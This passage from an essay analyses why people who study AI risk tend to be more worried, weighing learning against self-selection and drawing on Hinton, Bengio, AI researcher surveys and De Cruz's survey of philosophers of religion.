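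By this account, Hinton changed his mind because of new AI capabilities and an argument about learning that he was unusually well placed to make. The AI safety literature had little influence. He then spent much of his time thinking and speaking about the danger, so he would appear in a later survey as someone who had thought about it a great deal. His worry came before most of his study, which fits the self-selection explanation, but it was based on evidence.

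In an August 2023 blog post and later talks, Bengio recalled that he had encountered warnings about advanced AI years earlier but had not taken them very seriously because he thought human-level AI was far off. ChatGPT made him reconsider. He also came to think that he had avoided thinking about the risks partly because he wanted to feel good about his own work, and he described how worrying about his children's and grandchild's future affected him.

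The arguments alone had not changed Bengio's mind, but they helped him understand what he saw in 2023. This supports a version of the learning explanation in which someone can know an argument for years before new evidence leads them to change their estimate. It would also help explain why short texts and debates about distant systems often change people's estimates so little.

Their colleagues' influence is a less likely cause, since most of those in machine learning had long dismissed the danger. Still, the two men had known each other for decades and went public within months of each other, so each may have made it easier for the other. Deference to other people also lowered the probability Hinton stated. In 2024 he said that his own judgment put the risk above 50%, but that he usually said 10% to 20% because others he knew thought it was lower.

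LeCun had a similar background and saw the same advances, yet his estimate stayed close to zero, so new capabilities didn't lead even close colleagues to agree. Hinton and Bengio are also famous examples because they changed their minds. Interviewers rarely seek out professors who tried ChatGPT and remained unconcerned, so these stories can show that a change is possible but not how common it is.

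### People who became less worried

Some people who study AI risk do become less worried. Garfinkel came to doubt several classic arguments, six of the eleven concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates, and seven effective altruists in the panel stopped treating AI as a leading cause.

The records probably undercount people who lowered their estimates after studying AI risk. Suppose 100 people study it for five years, and 30 raise their estimates, 30 lower them and 40 don't change them. If 80% of those who raised their estimates stay in the field, but only 40% of those who lowered them do, a survey of those who remain will include 24 people who became more worried and 12 who became less worried. Study would then appear to raise estimates twice as often as it lowers them, even though equal numbers moved in each direction.

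A person who decides that the danger is small has good reasons to leave the field. They may want to work on something more useful, and they no longer have much reason to read the forums where researchers recruit survey respondents. They also have less reason to announce their change of mind, because it is less urgent than a warning and friends in the field may not welcome it.

The people who stay are unusual too, and we know about them because they had reasons other than worry to continue. Garfinkel kept working on AI because he still thought it was important, and the forecasters were paid to report their final estimates.

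Gates's follow-up of AI researchers lost few people, but it didn't record whether they had become more or less worried.

### Years of study and years of AI progress

Following the same person over time doesn't by itself isolate the effect of study. Someone who began studying AI risk in 2023 and answers a survey in 2026 has spent three years both reading and watching AI progress rapidly. If their estimate has risen, either could be the cause. The effective altruist panel has a milder version of this problem, since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, between the panel's two surveys.

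A survey taken on a single day avoids this difficulty because everyone has seen the same news by then. But people with more years of study also entered the field earlier, when it probably attracted a more unusual group. Years of study equal the survey year minus the year of entry, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed.

Comparing people who study AI risk with people who don't, over the same years, solves part of the problem. Suppose that between 2023 and 2026 the first group's estimates rise from 10% to 25%, and the second group's from 5% to 15%. The first group's rise is five percentage points larger, which suggests that study had an effect. In odds, however, the first group's estimates tripled and the second group's slightly more than tripled. Whether study had any effect in this example depends on which scale best describes how people respond to news.

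People who already expected rapid AI progress learn little when it arrives, but it may shock people who had never thought about AI. Progress could therefore close the gap between specialists' risk estimates and everyone else's, even if studying the risk created that gap.

The surveys also don't show that AI progress simply raises concern. Among effective altruists, AI risk has risen steadily as a cause priority since the first survey, and Pedersen and Moss found that by 2024 it shared first place with global health and poverty. But the median ESPAI respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance in both 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. The share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The two rounds had different respondents, so the fall may not reflect a change of mind, but there is no sign of a large rise in the first months after those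 releases.

Stated probabilities may also have risen because people feared ridicule less. *Diary of a Doomer*, a personal history of twelve years spent arguing about AI risk, reports that even in the 2020s the subject had "an aura of taboo". Researchers would hint at their concerns and watch how others reacted before saying more.

### What philosophers of religion believed beforehand

The same question has been asked in philosophy, about belief in God. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* reports that about 67% of respondents to the PhilPapers survey, a large poll of professional philosophers, accept or lean towards atheism.

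De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, reports that 72.3% of philosophers of religion in the PhilPapers survey were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. The sample had 931 people, 47 of them philosophers of religion. If nobody had changed their mind about theism, about a quarter of the theists would have chosen this specialism, compared with fewer than 2% of the non-theists. Much weaker selection among AI researchers would be enough to produce the small gap in the ESPAI.

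To learn more about the causes, De Cruz surveyed 139 philosophers of religion recruited through a mailing list and philosophy blogs. She asked why they had specialised in the field, what they believed, and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience among their reasons for specialising, and 33% mentioned philosophical interest. Only 7% said they wanted to spread or defend their faith.

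Seventeen people had gone from religious belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates who had just encountered the objections to theism, and 13 had gone the other way. Rasmussen (2022) points out in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?* that most of the respondents were theists, so there were far more believers who could lose their faith than non-believers who could gain it. The difference therefore may not mean that philosophy tends to weaken faith.

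De Cruz's figures for current theists, atheists and agnostics let us work out what these 118 people started out believing. The other 21 either didn't specify their beliefs or had beliefs that didn't fit these categories.

| Earlier belief | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious believer | 74 | 12 | 14% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 11 | 21 | 34% |

Non-believers were more than twice as likely to switch as believers, but there were fewer of them, so the numbers switching in each direction were almost equal. Believers made up 73% of the group originally, and theists make up 72% now. Nearly all of the gap between these specialists and other philosophers therefore existed from the start, as self-selection predicts. Skeptic Ink, a blog site, quotes an analysis of De Cruz's data that reaches the same conclusion.

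The 34% is not a good measure of how persuasive the arguments for God are, because the survey only included people who were still philosophers of religion. It would miss a believer who lost their faith and became a metaphysician, but would count as a convert someone who came to believe in God at twenty and then chose the specialism. One atheist respondent had entered the field because she lost her faith in an introductory philosophy course and had been trying to understand why ever since. Respondents also had to remember what they once believed, and De Cruz warns that philosophers may play down influences other than argument.

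The comparison with AI risk, which a forum commenter used to dismiss surveys of worried specialists, is only partly fair. Most people acquire a religion, or grow up without one, long before they read any philosophy, but hardly anyone grows up with a view about extinction through AI. Carlsmith first heard of the danger at a picnic, so no earlier opinion about it could have drawn him to the subject. The evidence about God also changes little from year to year, whereas new AI systems give people who study AI risk new reasons to revise their estimates.

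For people without a prior view, another of De Cruz's examples may fit better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a sharp distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of facts about the world, while most Harvard students rejected it. Few of them can have chosen a university for its position on this question, so selection is unlikely to explain the difference. The students probably picked up their views from their teachers and fellow students.

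A better test comes from philosophy, where PhilPeople, the site that hosts the 2020 PhilPapers survey, compares the survey's 2020 results with those from 2009, both within the same departments and among the same people. If a department's views have shifted but those of its long-standing members have not, the change came from people joining and leaving. AI Impacts could make the same comparison with its repeat respondents, provided it also reported how many people had stopped answering.
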